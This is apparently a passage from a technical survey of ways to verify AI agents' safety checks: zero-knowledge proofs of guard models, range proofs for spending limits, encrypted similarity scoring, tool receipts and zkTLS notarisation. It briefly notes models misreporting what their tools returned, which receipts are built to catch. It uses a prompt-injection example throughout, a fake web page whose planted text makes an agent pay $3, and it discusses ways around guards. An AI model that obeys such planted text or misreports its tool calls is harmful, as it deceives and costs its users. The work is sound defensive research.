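zkAgent covers more of an agent's work. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, prove a complete run in which a model calls tools and reads their results, and attach a smaller proof to each tool result to show that the operator did not make it up. For one run of a coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28 seconds. The proof shows that the tool results are authentic and that the model processed them correctly, but an authentic result can still contain a planted instruction.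 To cover screening, the run would have to include the guard as one of its steps.

The time for that run is a poor guide to proving times for large models. On GPT-2, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token for a transcript of 512 tokens, or about 205 seconds. On the same hardware and at the same rate per parameter, the reference check would take more than a day. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent is 767 times faster than zkGPT, mainly because it proves the whole transcript in one pass through the model, while zkGPT needs a separate proof for each token. If zkGPT makes 512 proofs, each takes only about 1.5 times as long as zkAgent's single proof. A guard that answers in one word needs only one pass anyway, so it would gain very little from this method.

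NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer. Once the model has run, the prover has the input and output of every layer, so different machines can prove the layers at the same time. A chain of hashes links the proofs. Wang reports that verifying 12 layers takes about 22 milliseconds. According to noze, Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and projected a proving time of 68 seconds per layer for a width of 768, the width of GPT-2. At that rate, proving a 12-layer model would take about 14 minutes on one machine or a little over a minute on a dozen, at the same total price. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has a width of 4,096, far outside the measured range. Sable cannot divide its work this way, because the proof of each layer begins with a claim left over from the layer above.

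The company Attestable has published the most attractive figures, but outsiders cannot yet check them. noze quotes them from a technical post of August 2026 in which Attestable describes them as alpha results. With a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, the company reports proving 53 tokens per second for one input of 16,000 tokens and 77 for a batch of four inputs of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to verify. The post gives no total proving time, but at those rates proving would take about 5 minutes for the long input and 3.5 minutes for the batch.

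Those speeds are believable, since they are only 20% to 30% higher than Sable's on a model of about the same size. The small proofs and quick verification are harder to assess. Attestable had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis by mid-August, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to forge a proof.

### The proved guard is a slightly different model

A proof about an integer model does not apply to the floating-point model it was derived from. Solberg found that the integer and floating-point versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token 86.3% of the time on Wikipedia text. Ordinary 8-bit versions of the model, which operators already use to save memory, agreed with the original 94% to 96% of the time. FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick agreed with its original more often than Sable's did, at 93.2% and 90.6% of positions in two sets of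 text.

The effect on complete answers was smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model picks a letter, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. This test is the closest to a guard's task because only one token counts. The newer Qwen3 models had lower confidence in their answers on this exam, and the same amount of rounding error changed more of those answers. A guard's verdicts are therefore most likely to change on borderline pages, which attackers also aim for. Before relying on a proved guard, an operator would have to remeasure missed attacks and false alarms on the integer version.

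Song objects that this approach fails if the operator still serves the floating-point model. That model and the version used for the proof will sometimes disagree, and an honest operator then cannot prove the answer the user received. A missing proof can also leak information about the hidden computation. Song proposes proving a random sample of the original floating-point computation instead.

A simpler option for a guard's operator is to run the integer version as the guard, so that the verdict and the proof always match. The main disadvantage is speed. Solberg's software took 1.24 seconds to read 4,096 tokens with the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, while standard software took 0.46 seconds with an 8-bit version. If the same ratio held for the reference guard, its 0.2 seconds would become about half a second, which would use up the time allowed for each check.

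Attackers might also try to prevent a proof. Some inputs could push a number in the integer model outside its permitted range, which would force an honest prover to stop. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences meant to cause trouble, some of which repeated typical injection phrases. But an attacker who knows the weights could search for one, so the agent should treat a missing proof as a failed check. Otherwise, an attacker or a dishonest operator could get a page through by making sure no proof appears.

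### The reference check with a proof

Nobody has published a proving time for the reference check, so the figures here are extrapolations. If Sable's time is proportional to the number of parameters, a guard with 8 billion parameters would take

92.5 × 8 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 23 seconds

and cost about 1.6 cents. The true time may be longer. Counted over all layers, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 40% as many attention heads as Qwen2.5-32B, although it has only 25% as many parameters. If the whole proof grew with the number of heads, it would take 37 seconds and cost 2.6 cents.

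Even so, Sable is much faster than zkLLM, which would take more than 16 minutes at its rate. It also removes the 15-fold advantage over zkLLM that Pal and colleagues reported for their MPC protocol. Sable would prove a pass over 4,096 tokens in about the time that protocol took for 131. Unlike MPC, however, Sable does not hide the page from the operator.

The user waits for more than the proving:

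delay = proving time + proof size ÷ bandwidth + verification time

The reference guard has 32 layers, half as many as Qwen2.5-32B. If proof size and verification time also halve, Sable's proof would be about 71 megabytes. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take 6 seconds, and verifying it on one processor core would take about 9 seconds.

The table applies the same method to the other two systems. The FlashProve figures are based on the assumptions that the page fills four places in a batch of 24 and that the customer checks the four proofs at the same time on separate cores. They use the size and verification time of each proof measured on the larger model, without adjustment. The Attestable figures are based on an assumed batch of four pages and the upper end of the reported sizes and verification times.

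| Method | Proving | Download | Verification | One check | 20 checks in sequence | GPU price of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without a proof | none | none | none | 0.2 s | 4 s | 0.28 cents |
| Sable | 23 s | 6 s | 9 s | 38 s | 13 minutes | 32 cents |
| FlashProve | 110 s | 6 s | 21 s | 2.3 minutes | 46 minutes | 26 cents |
| Attestable (company's alpha figures) | 55 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | 56 s | 19 minutes | 19 cents |

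A proved check costs about 70 to 110 times as much as running the guard without a proof. For a task that involves a large payment, a customer might find 32 cents trivial, but someone waiting for an answer would not accept a 13-minute delay. The waits for FlashProve and Attestable would be longer if the operator had to wait for other pages to fill the agent's batch.

Faster proving alone would not bring Sable within the limit, because downloading and verifying twenty proofs would take about 5 minutes even if they took no time to generate. A faster verifier would help. Much of Solberg's runs in Python, and a fully compiled version should need only a few seconds for the full 32-billion-parameter model. A more thorough remedy is *recursion*, in which the prover makes a second, smaller proof that a verifier would accept the first, and the customer downloads and checks only the second. Solberg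 has built only one component of this, which proves the verifier's hashing and would add about 6% to the proving time.

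## Which cryptographic checks finish within a second?

A proof for the reference check takes so long because it has to cover a guard's whole run, about 66 trillion operations. A single processor core can prove a statement about one hidden number in milliseconds, because that statement involves far less computation.

### A limit on a hidden number

In August 2026, Gopalakrishna built a gateway for proofs of this size. In the test case, a trading agent wants to place an order for a client, and a risk agent must confirm that the order is no larger than $10 million. Normally, the trading agent would send the amount or simply claim that it is within the limit. With the gateway, it sends a proof:

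1. A governance team writes the rule and signs it. The gateway checks the signature every time it reads the rule, so a hijacked agent cannot register a looser limit.
2. The gateway issues a fresh context for the request. It contains a random number that the gateway never reuses, the order's identifier, the rule's version, the names of both agents and the time.
3. A program located next to the data reads the amount, commits to it and proves that it is within the limit. The program includes the context in the hash that supplies the proof's random challenges, so the proof is valid only for this request.
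4. The gateway verifies the proof and logs the result. This step involves no language model, so planted text cannot influence it.

The prover commits to the amount v by publishing

C = vG + rH

where r is a random number that only the prover knows, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly reverse the multiplication. This is a *Pedersen commitment*. It hides the amount because, for every possible v, some r would give the same C. The prover cannot switch to a different amount later, since that would require knowing which multiple of G equals H.

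Suppose the order is 7, the limit is 10 and r is 4, so C = 7G + 4H. The gateway can calculate

10G − C = 3G − 4H

which is a commitment to 3, the amount left under the limit, although the gateway sees neither the 3 nor the 7. The prover then gives a *range proof* that both hidden numbers lie between 0 and 15. If the order were 12, the remainder would be −2. The arithmetic wraps around, so −2 counts as an enormous number far outside the range, and the prover could not make a valid proof. The order itself also needs a range proof, because otherwise an order of −5 would pass.

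The simplest range proof writes 7 in binary as 0111, commits to each digit separately, and shows that each one is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The gateway multiplies the four commitments by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and checks that they add up to C. With 32 digits, Gopalakrishna's Python version of this method took about 0.75 seconds to make a proof and as long again to verify it. *Bulletproofs*, a method that Gopalakrishna ran in a faster programming language, handles all the digits together and repeatedly halves the length of the list. Each doubling of the number of digits therefore adds only 64 bytes to the proof:

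| Binary digits | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |

Gopalakrishna gives the 32-digit figures for a limit check, but they cover one range, and a limit check needs two. A joint proof for two 32-digit numbers is the same size as a proof for one 64-digit number, so the last row is more realistic. Even with that row's figures, 20 consecutive checks take less than 0.3 seconds, plus the network delay.

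These times were measured, whereas those reported for the Aegis Protocol, a 2025 proposal for similar proofs, were simulated. According to Gopalakrishna, its evaluation drew the proving times from a statistical distribution and did not run the proofs.

The gateway behaved as intended in all eleven of Gopalakrishna's adversarial tests. It rejected proofs with one altered bit, old proofs sent with a new request or a new version of the rule, and rules without the governance team's signature. Changing a log entry broke the chain of hashes that links the entries. The gateway also rejected all 2,000 attempts to pass off a 2 as a binary digit. These tests can reveal bugs in the code, but the method's security depends on mathematical proofs about Bulletproofs. In another test, agents connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool calls. The gateway blocked an order without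 a proof and an order that reused another order's proof.

This protection works only if every order has to go through the gateway. It also doesn't verify that the committed amount is correct. Anyone watching the traffic can still see when an agent asks for a check, which may reveal that a client is trading.

A limit would not have stopped the $3 payment on the fake library page either. A list of approved payees would have been more useful. The gateway's design allows for proofs that a hidden value is on a list, but Gopalakrishna has not yet measured how long these proofs take.

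An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, which is a reason to hide the rule as well. *ERC-8354*, a proposed standard for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, would let an agent prove that a policy allows its action without publishing the policy. Each proof specifies the agent and the address that may carry out the action, and can be used only once, before an expiry time. An attacker could still learn something about a hidden limit by trying different amounts.

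Proofs about text take longer because the statement grows with the text. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a proof that two hidden outputs match closely enough, intended to show that an agent still behaves like its declared model. Proving takes about 174 milliseconds for outputs of size 1K and 750 milliseconds for 4K, while verification takes about 1.3 milliseconds at either size. The proof doesn't show that the declared model produced the second output, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the model.

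### Similarity to known unsafe calls

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, which lets an outside firm score an agent's proposed tool call without reading it. In the paper's example, an office agent can read internal prices but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email is allowed, an auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the content and its source, which the company may not want to show to an outside firm.

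SealCall checks the action that an agent proposes after reading a page, rather than screening the page beforehand. With the fake library page, the agent would read the planted text and propose the $3 payment. SealCall would then examine the payment together with the user's request and any passages from the page that contain the payment details. It would miss planted text that changed only the agent's answer to the user.

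On the user's side, a small language model turns the selected text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. SealCall adds facts about the call, such as the name of the tool and whether each detail came from the user or from a tool result. It then compresses everything into a vector z, which has 256 numbers in the version that Luo and colleagues timed. The user's side encrypts z with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the auditor, who compares it with 16 encrypted vectors p₁ to p₁₆ from calls known to be unsafe. The score is

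s = max(z·p₁, z·p₂, …, z·p₁₆)

where each dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. The auditor computes the 16 products without decrypting anything. The user's side decrypts them, picks the largest and blocks the call if it reaches a threshold. If the call passes, the user's side releases the exact copy that it saved before the audit, so the agent cannot change the recipient in the meantime.

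The encrypted part needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 multiplications, compared with about 33 trillion in the reference check. All 4,096 take place in one step, so the ciphertexts never need the slow refreshing that larger models require. Scoring took an average of 0.176 seconds on one thread of a laptop processor. All 760 recorded decisions, from SealCall and three alternative scoring methods, matched those made without encryption.

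The embedding model took 0.485 seconds to make the vector on the same processor, longer than the encrypted scoring, even though it works on unencrypted text. A whole check took 0.663 seconds on average, and one in 20 took more than 1.158 seconds. The user's side sends and receives about 0.46 megabytes per check, which would add about 0.09 seconds at 100 megabits per second with a 50-millisecond round trip. That brings the average to roughly 0.75 seconds, so 20 checks would take 15 seconds. A graphics processor could shorten the embedding step and probably bring the total below 10 seconds.

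However, few customers may need the encrypted step. A customer who had the auditor's vectors could do the scoring in 19 microseconds, about 9,000 times faster than with encryption. SealCall doesn't reliably keep those vectors secret from the customer anyway. A customer who submits a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gets back one number from each of the auditor's vectors, so 256 such queries, each with the 1 in a different position, would recover all of them in about 45 seconds of computing time. An auditor who accepts that risk could send the vectors to the customer instead. SealCall also assumes that the auditor follows the protocol, so a dishonest auditor could return a false score.

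Luo and colleagues tested the scoring on 1,252 tool calls from public records of agents at work, 535 of them unsafe. SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840 and wrongly flagged 11.2% of safe calls. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 91% of harmless 20-call tasks. Logistic regression, which, like a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, was better and faster, with an F1 score of 0.913 and an encrypted scoring time of 0.043 seconds.

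Much of this accuracy seems to come from superficial clues. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, a classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, while SealCall scored 0.812. Luo and colleagues also wrote 80 pairs of cases with the same call and history but different user permissions, for example naming a different recipient. They worded each case in two ways, giving four versions per pair. Neither SealCall nor any alternative they tried on these cases got all four versions right for any pair. SealCall therefore flags calls that resemble earlier unsafe ones but does not reliably detect whether the user allowed the call.

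### Could a small guard have a proof within a second?

A small guard model reads the text itself, so a proof that it ran would cover more than a number or a similarity score. Gopalakrishna describes NiyamAI, a 2026 system by Katkar and colleagues that allows a tool call only with a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. The proof hides the judge's weights but not the text. Unlike Bulletproofs, it also needs a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates the system's public parameters from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

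Suppose the judge has 86 million parameters, like the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors that Liu tested. If Sable's proving time were proportional to the number of parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens would take

92.5 × 0.086 ÷ 32.5 ≈ 0.24 seconds

This figure is almost certainly too low. Qu and colleagues needed 21.8 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 with zkGPT. If the time scales with the number of parameters, a guard with 86 million parameters would take 15 seconds on the same processor. Their input was also much shorter than a web page, as one of their calculations implies it had 32 tokens. Lookups for rounding and exponentials took over half the time.

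Proofs for small models have taken well over a second in other measurements too. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkGPT on a machine with 192 cores. A proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while running the model took less than a tenth of a second. Using more than 16 threads made no difference because the processor cores were waiting for data from memory. They then split the proof into parts that separate cores could work on at the same time. This made proving up to 6.84 times faster, but the proof for 64 tokens would still take more than 20 seconds.

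Part of the time needed to produce a proof is fixed, however small the model or input. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of the smallest GPT-2 model on 16 tokens took about 104 seconds, and increasing the input from 4 to 32 tokens made proving take only about 1.8 times as long. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a model with just 250,000 parameters. An older tool, ezkl, took 237 seconds for the same model.

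Sable also has such an overhead. Solberg found that proving one layer of a large model involved about 4,600 very short rounds of sumcheck, which took 80 milliseconds in total. The number of rounds depends mainly on how many times a table can be halved, so it falls slowly as the model gets smaller. A guard with 12 layers, like GPT-2, would spend nearly a second on these rounds alone.

The proving time could be several times higher, because it may fall more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about training, includes proving times for models of different sizes on 512 tokens. The proof for one model took only 8.3 times as long as the proof for a model with 1/104 as many parameters (130.6 seconds instead of 15.7). If Sable's proving time fell with model size at the same rate, the small guard would take about 6 seconds.

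Batching would not help an agent waiting for one verdict. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single input of 1,024 tokens, over six times its average per input in a batch of 24.

After waiting 1 to 6 seconds for the proof, the customer would have to download and check it. If the size of a Sable proof and the time to check it depend on the number of layers, a proof for 12 layers would be about 26 megabytes, which would take 2 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second and about 3.5 seconds to check on one core. A zkGPT proof is only 101 kilobytes and takes 0.35 seconds to check, but it takes far longer to make. No published system combines Sable's proving speed with a proof that small.

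| Check | One check | 20 checks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden number within a limit (Gopalakrishna, two ranges) | 13 ms | 0.27 s |
| Match between two hidden outputs (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*) | 0.18–0.75 s | 3.5–15 s |
| Similarity to known unsafe calls (Luo and colleagues) | 0.66 s | 13 s |
| Proof for a guard with 86 million parameters (estimate) | 7–12 s | 2–4 minutes |

The first three rows leave out network delays. For the small guard, the GPU time for 20 proofs would cost 1 to 9 cents.

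If the small guard's weights are public, a proof has little advantage over running the guard again. One run over 4,096 tokens takes about 0.7 trillion operations, which a laptop with a modest graphics chip can do in about a second, less time than verifying the Sable proof would take. A proof is more useful when the weights are secret, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them.

### What rules and similarity scores cannot read

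All the checks that finish within a second compare numbers, strings or vectors. None of them can interpret a page's text to determine whether a paragraph is addressed to the agent instead of the user. A predicate proof can cover a danger only after someone has expressed it as a rule.

When a check can be written as a rule, the rule can be more reliable than a model judge. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tests rules for agents that make payments on blockchains. Before the agent signs a transaction, a *solver*, a program that works through logical formulas, checks what the transaction can do. The method doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs. In 120 scenarios, the rules prevented 93.3% of attacks and an LLM judge prevented 58.3%. The judge approved every deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money between blockchains, because the calls were identical to those for a real bridge.

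When given a simulation of each transaction, the judge approved 98% of harmless transactions instead of 85%, and caught all five attacks that used a fake trading pool. But it also approved all five attacks in which the pool's owner could change the program later, up from two of five. In those attacks, the simulation showed a pool that was still harmless.

The judge was better at refusing transactions that were risky but had not yet done any harm, since such transactions don't violate a rule about effects. *AgentTrust* (2026) measures how much adding a judge improves a set of rules. On 630 agent actions, the rules alone missed 6.1% of the unsafe ones. With a judge that intervened only when it was confident, the system missed 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%. Even the smallest judge tested caught the attacks that depended on meaning, which the rules had missed. Larger judges mainly reduced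 false alarms.

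## How can an agent know where an input came from?

Rules, judges and proofs check only the data they receive. If an amount or a page was false before it arrived, a check can work as designed and still give the wrong answer. A user may therefore want evidence of where an input came from, but such evidence doesn't show that the input is safe to read.

The fake library page is on the attackers' own website, so a perfect proof of origin would only confirm that the agent fetched it from there. Knowing the origin helps when a rule uses it, such as a rule that payment details must come from the payee's own site. But attackers can also plant text on other people's sites, through reviews, comments and emails.

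### A valid proof about a false amount

Gopalakrishna's gateway can verify within milliseconds that a hidden order is below a limit. However, the proof covers only the amount in the commitment and does not connect it to the firm's *system of record*, the database that holds the real order. Suppose the limit is $10 million and the real order is $12.5 million. A hijacked agent that controls the prover can commit to $7 million and correctly prove that $7 million is within the limit. The gateway accepts the proof because the request identifies the order without stating its amount. Gopalakrishna calls this the *source-integrity gap* and considers it a more serious limitation than the time needed to make proofs.

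Companies that deal with each other through agents have the same problem. In an example from CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's carbon footprint is low, but the records are confidential. A predicate proof could show that the footprint is below a threshold without revealing the figure, but the supplier could have invented the figure. CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the British research agency ARIA, plans to work on both the proofs and ways to bind data to its source.

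Gopalakrishna's preferred remedy is to put the prover next to the system of record. The agent then never holds the amount, so planted text cannot make it commit to a different one. The source also signs the commitment so nobody can replace it on the way to the gateway. Alternatively, the source can send the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment. The agent then sees the amount but still keeps it from other agents. Gopalakrishna calls this option less secure but says it is possible without changes to the source system. However, something on the source's side would still have to produce the signatures.

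A third option is to run the prover in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which signs an *attestation* stating which program it ran. Sending an attestation alongside a proof is not enough, because a dishonest agent could combine a genuine attestation from one request with a proof made elsewhere. Gopalakrishna's design therefore ties each to the other:

1. The gateway issues one random number, which both the attestation and the proof must use.
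2. The program in the enclave reads the amount and commits to it. The enclave then signs an attestation containing a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the random number and the order's identifier. Nobody can reuse this attestation with a different commitment.
3. The program includes a hash of the attestation in the data that determine the proof's random challenges. Nobody can then present the proof with a different attestation.

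The governance team also signs a fingerprint of the approved program, so a hijacked agent cannot substitute a prover of its own.

Gopalakrishna has tested this design only against a mock authority, software that signs attestations with a key anyone can work out. The tests show that the parts fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatches, but they do not test security on real hardware. They also exposed a fault in an early version. The prover always included an attestation, but the gateway expected one only if the governance team had registered a fingerprint, so without a fingerprint every proof failed. Gopalakrishna has not yet measured how long the gateway would take to check a real attestation, which would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof. Every new build of the prover would need a new signed fingerprint.

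Even a real attestation identifies only the program, not the data it received. An enclave on Amazon's Nitro system has no network connection of its own and reaches the order database through a host machine, which could connect it to a fake database. To prevent this, the approved program must include a way to recognise the real database and must open an encrypted connection to it that ends inside the enclave. The host can then delay or block the data but cannot change it.

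An attack called TEE.fail also puts an enclave's attestation keys at risk from anyone who has physical access to the machine, about $1,000 and 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

### Signatures and receipts

The simplest evidence of origin is a digital signature. The source signs its data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single character of the data makes the signature invalid. Old data, such as an outdated price, still passes this check, so the signed data should include the time or a random number chosen by the recipient.

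*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi et al., 2026) applies signatures to an agent's tool requests. The system puts each request into a *manifest*, a structured, timestamped record that separates what the user sees from what the model receives. If the manifest follows a set of rules, a secure hardware module signs its hash. The system checks the signature before the tool runs and adds the manifest to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. In tests with up to 50,000 requests, it rejected expired and malformed ones.

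Checking a manifest took a median of 1.9 milliseconds for requests from GPT-4-turbo and about 4.7 milliseconds for those from LLaMA-3.5, the slowest of three models. A signature check doesn't depend on which model wrote the request, so the difference must come from another part of the system. The total overhead stayed below 5%.

About a fifth of the checks failed, mostly because the system had revoked a signing key. Rejecting a revoked key is correct, but an operator who is slow to replace it would lose a lot of work. If a task needed 20 calls and each had an independent 20% chance of failing, only about 1% of such tasks would finish.

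A signed manifest shows that the operator's system approved a request and that nobody changed it afterwards. It doesn't show where the result came from, because the tool signs nothing. The system records a hash of the tool's output for auditors.

*Receipts* cover the results as well. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes them as a faster alternative to systems such as zkAgent, and uses them to catch agents that misreport what their tools returned. In Basu's system, called NabaOS, the software that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts and the time. The software adds an *HMAC*, a hash computed from the data and a secret key, and keeps the key from the language model. If the model tells the user that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records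 three, NabaOS flags the claim.

Basu's HMAC formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu states that changing the number would invalidate the receipt. To be safe, the software would have to recompute both from the saved output, whose hash the HMAC covers.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 synthetic responses with planted errors and 600 without. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. Its lowest detection rate was 78.4%, for invented web sources. Basu reports an overall rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added 12 milliseconds per response.

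Some of these checks work only if the model follows instructions. NabaOS instructs the model to label each claim as a tool result, an inference or something else, and to cite a receipt for it. Models did this 85% to 92% of the time. A dishonest model could label an inference as a tool result, but it couldn't create a receipt for a call that never happened.

A receipt is still valid if the tool returned false data or a page with planted text. It also doesn't protect a customer against a dishonest operator. The same key is used to create and check an HMAC, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

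If another company's agent did the work, NabaOS has no receipts and must check the results in other ways, such as fetching the cited pages again. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. It can expose an invented source, but a website may show NabaOS a different page from the one the agent saw.

### Splitting the key to a web session

Most websites don't sign their pages. They use TLS, a protocol that protects data travelling between the website and its visitor. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (TLSNotary, 2026) explains that both sides of a TLS connection hold the same key for encrypting and authenticating data. The visitor knows that a reply is genuine because only the website could have sent it. But the visitor could use the same key to write a different reply, so neither a saved copy of the session nor a proof made afterwards can show anyone else that the reply is genuine.

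*zkTLS* systems fix it by adding a witness while the session is still running. TLSNotary, an open-source project, calls this witness a *notary*. The notary and the client, here the agent's operator, each hold a share of the session key, much as the servers in the MPC examples held shares of a number. A session goes as follows:

1. Before connecting, the client and the notary prepare *garbled circuits*, the encrypted logic circuits on which this form of MPC runs.
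2. The client connects to the website. The client and the notary carry out their side of the TLS handshake together, and each ends up with only a share of the key. To the website, this looks like an ordinary visitor.
3. The client writes the request, and the two encrypt it together. The notary never sees the text.
4. The website authenticates its reply with the whole key. The notary withholds its share during the session, so the client cannot forge a reply. The two then decrypt the real reply together, and only the client can read it.
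5. The notary signs an attestation with commitments to what the client and the website exchanged.
6. The client gives the customer the attestation, the website's certificate and any parts of the exchange it wants to reveal, with a zero-knowledge proof that these parts match the commitments.

The client could therefore show a bank balance and hide the account number. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a notary learns only the time of the session, the lengths of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption.

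The customer has to trust the notary not to collude with the client, because together they hold the whole key and could invent a session. An operator who wants to deceive customers would choose a notary willing to collude, so the customer should choose the notary. The customer could also require attestations from several notaries. TLSNotary splits the key between only two parties, so each notary would need its own session, and using three notaries would triple the data. Splitting one notary's role among several companies would be safer still, but the TLSNotary project considers this impractical for now.

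A user who is waiting for an agent may not need a notary, because the user's own device is online during the session and can take the notary's place. The user then doesn't have to trust a third party. The user needs a notary's attestation only to convince people who were not part of the session, such as a later auditor.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative called *proxy mode*. The client holds the whole key, but all its traffic passes through the notary, which records the encrypted data but cannot read it. Afterwards, the client proves in zero knowledge that its key belongs to the recorded handshake, and the notary checks that the same key authenticated the recorded data. The client cannot change the reply because the notary already has the encrypted original.

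This mode requires more trust in the network. An attacker who can redirect the notary's traffic could connect it to a fake website. The notary also learns which website the client is using. The connection reaches the website from the notary's address, and the website may block it if that address belongs to a data centre.

### Time and data for a notarised session

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times from May 2026 for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply, with a small part of each hidden. The network speeds and latencies come from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026).

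| Connection | Split key (MPC) | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, 20 Mbps, 20 ms | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G, 30 Mbps, 30 ms | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre, 100 Mbps, 15 ms | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

On the cable connection, preparation takes about 13 of the 14.5 seconds, mostly to upload about 30 megabytes of garbled circuits. An agent in a data centre would have a faster connection. At 1 gigabit per second and 25 milliseconds of latency, proxy mode takes about 1 second and the split key takes 1.8 times as long. Distance adds latency, which slows both modes; the split-key handshake alone takes about 40 rounds of messages. At 100 megabits per second and 200 milliseconds of latency, a session takes 13.3 seconds with a split key and 6.2 seconds in proxy mode.

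The amount of data depends far more on the request than on the reply. For a protocol upgrade planned for 2025, TLSNotary projected that the client would upload

megabytes = 25 + 10 × kilobytes sent + 0.04 × kilobytes received

This gives 35 megabytes for the session in the benchmark, slightly more than the 30 that TLSNotary reports. A reply as long as the reference page, about 18 kilobytes of plain text, would add less than 1 megabyte. But each extra kilobyte in the request, for example from a long login cookie, would add 10 megabytes, which would take 4 seconds on the cable connection.

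Hiding part of a long reply also takes time. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that hiding one byte of a 51-kilobyte reply adds about 3 seconds on the cable connection. If the client reveals the whole reply, it can give the notary the key for data sent by the website, and the notary can decrypt the reply. The session then takes about 14.5 seconds with a split key, or 1.6 seconds in proxy mode, for any reply between 1 and 51 kilobytes. An agent could always use this method for public web pages, since they contain nothing to hide. If the website shows everyone the same version, though, it would be simpler for the customer to fetch the page directly.

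These times may already be a little too high, since TLSNotary announced further speed improvements with its Beta 1 release in November 2026. A more serious limitation is that TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2. In May 2026, the roadmap from PSE, the research group behind the project, listed work on the newer TLS 1.3 as paused. Most websites still accept TLS 1.2, but a notarised session would fail with one that doesn't. The browser company Brave developed a protocol for TLS 1.3 called DiStefano. Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* notes that several other zkTLS systems, including DECO and Janus, also lacked explicit support for TLS 1.3.

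Some companies use hardware instead. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live* (2026) reports that Peer, a payment service, moved its checks from zkTLS to an Amazon enclave and cut the time they take from about 30 seconds to less than 1. TLSNotary, which admits it is not neutral, objects that users' privacy now depends on the chip vendor's attestation rather than on cryptography.

### The delay for one tool result

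The signature row below uses the times Jamshidi and colleagues measured for manifests, because checking a signature on a result should take about as long. The split-key row gives a range, from a fast data-centre connection to cable.

| Evidence of origin | One result | 20 results in sequence | Must the source cooperate? | Who could still fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by the source | 2–5 ms | 0.04–0.09 s | Yes, it has to sign | Anyone with the source's private key |
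| Receipt (Basu) | 12 ms | 0.24 s | No | The operator |
| Notarised session, proxy mode | 1.0–1.6 s | 20–32 s | No, but it may block the notary | Client and notary together, or an attacker on the network |
| Notarised session, split key | 2–14.5 s | 40 s to 5 minutes | No | Client and notary together |

Even the slowest method costs little. Twenty split-key sessions transfer about 600 megabytes, which would cost 0.6 cents at 1 cent per gigabyte, though a user on a limited mobile plan would notice the data use.

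Receipts are fast enough for every tool call and suit users who trust the operator but not the model. Users who distrust the operator need a signature from the source or a notarised session. Notarising all 20 inputs would exceed the 10-second limit even in proxy mode. Notarising only the most important one, such as the bank's reply before a large payment, would take less than 2 seconds in proxy mode on any of the three consumer connections.

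## Can the slow part be moved out of the user's way?

A task with 20 fully proved checks would keep a user waiting about 13 minutes, although the guard needs only about 4 seconds to reach its verdicts. Nearly all the delay comes from producing and checking the evidence that the guard ran. An operator could release each verdict at once and deliver the evidence later, prove only a random sample of the work, or rely on hardware attestation instead.

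### Acting first and proving later

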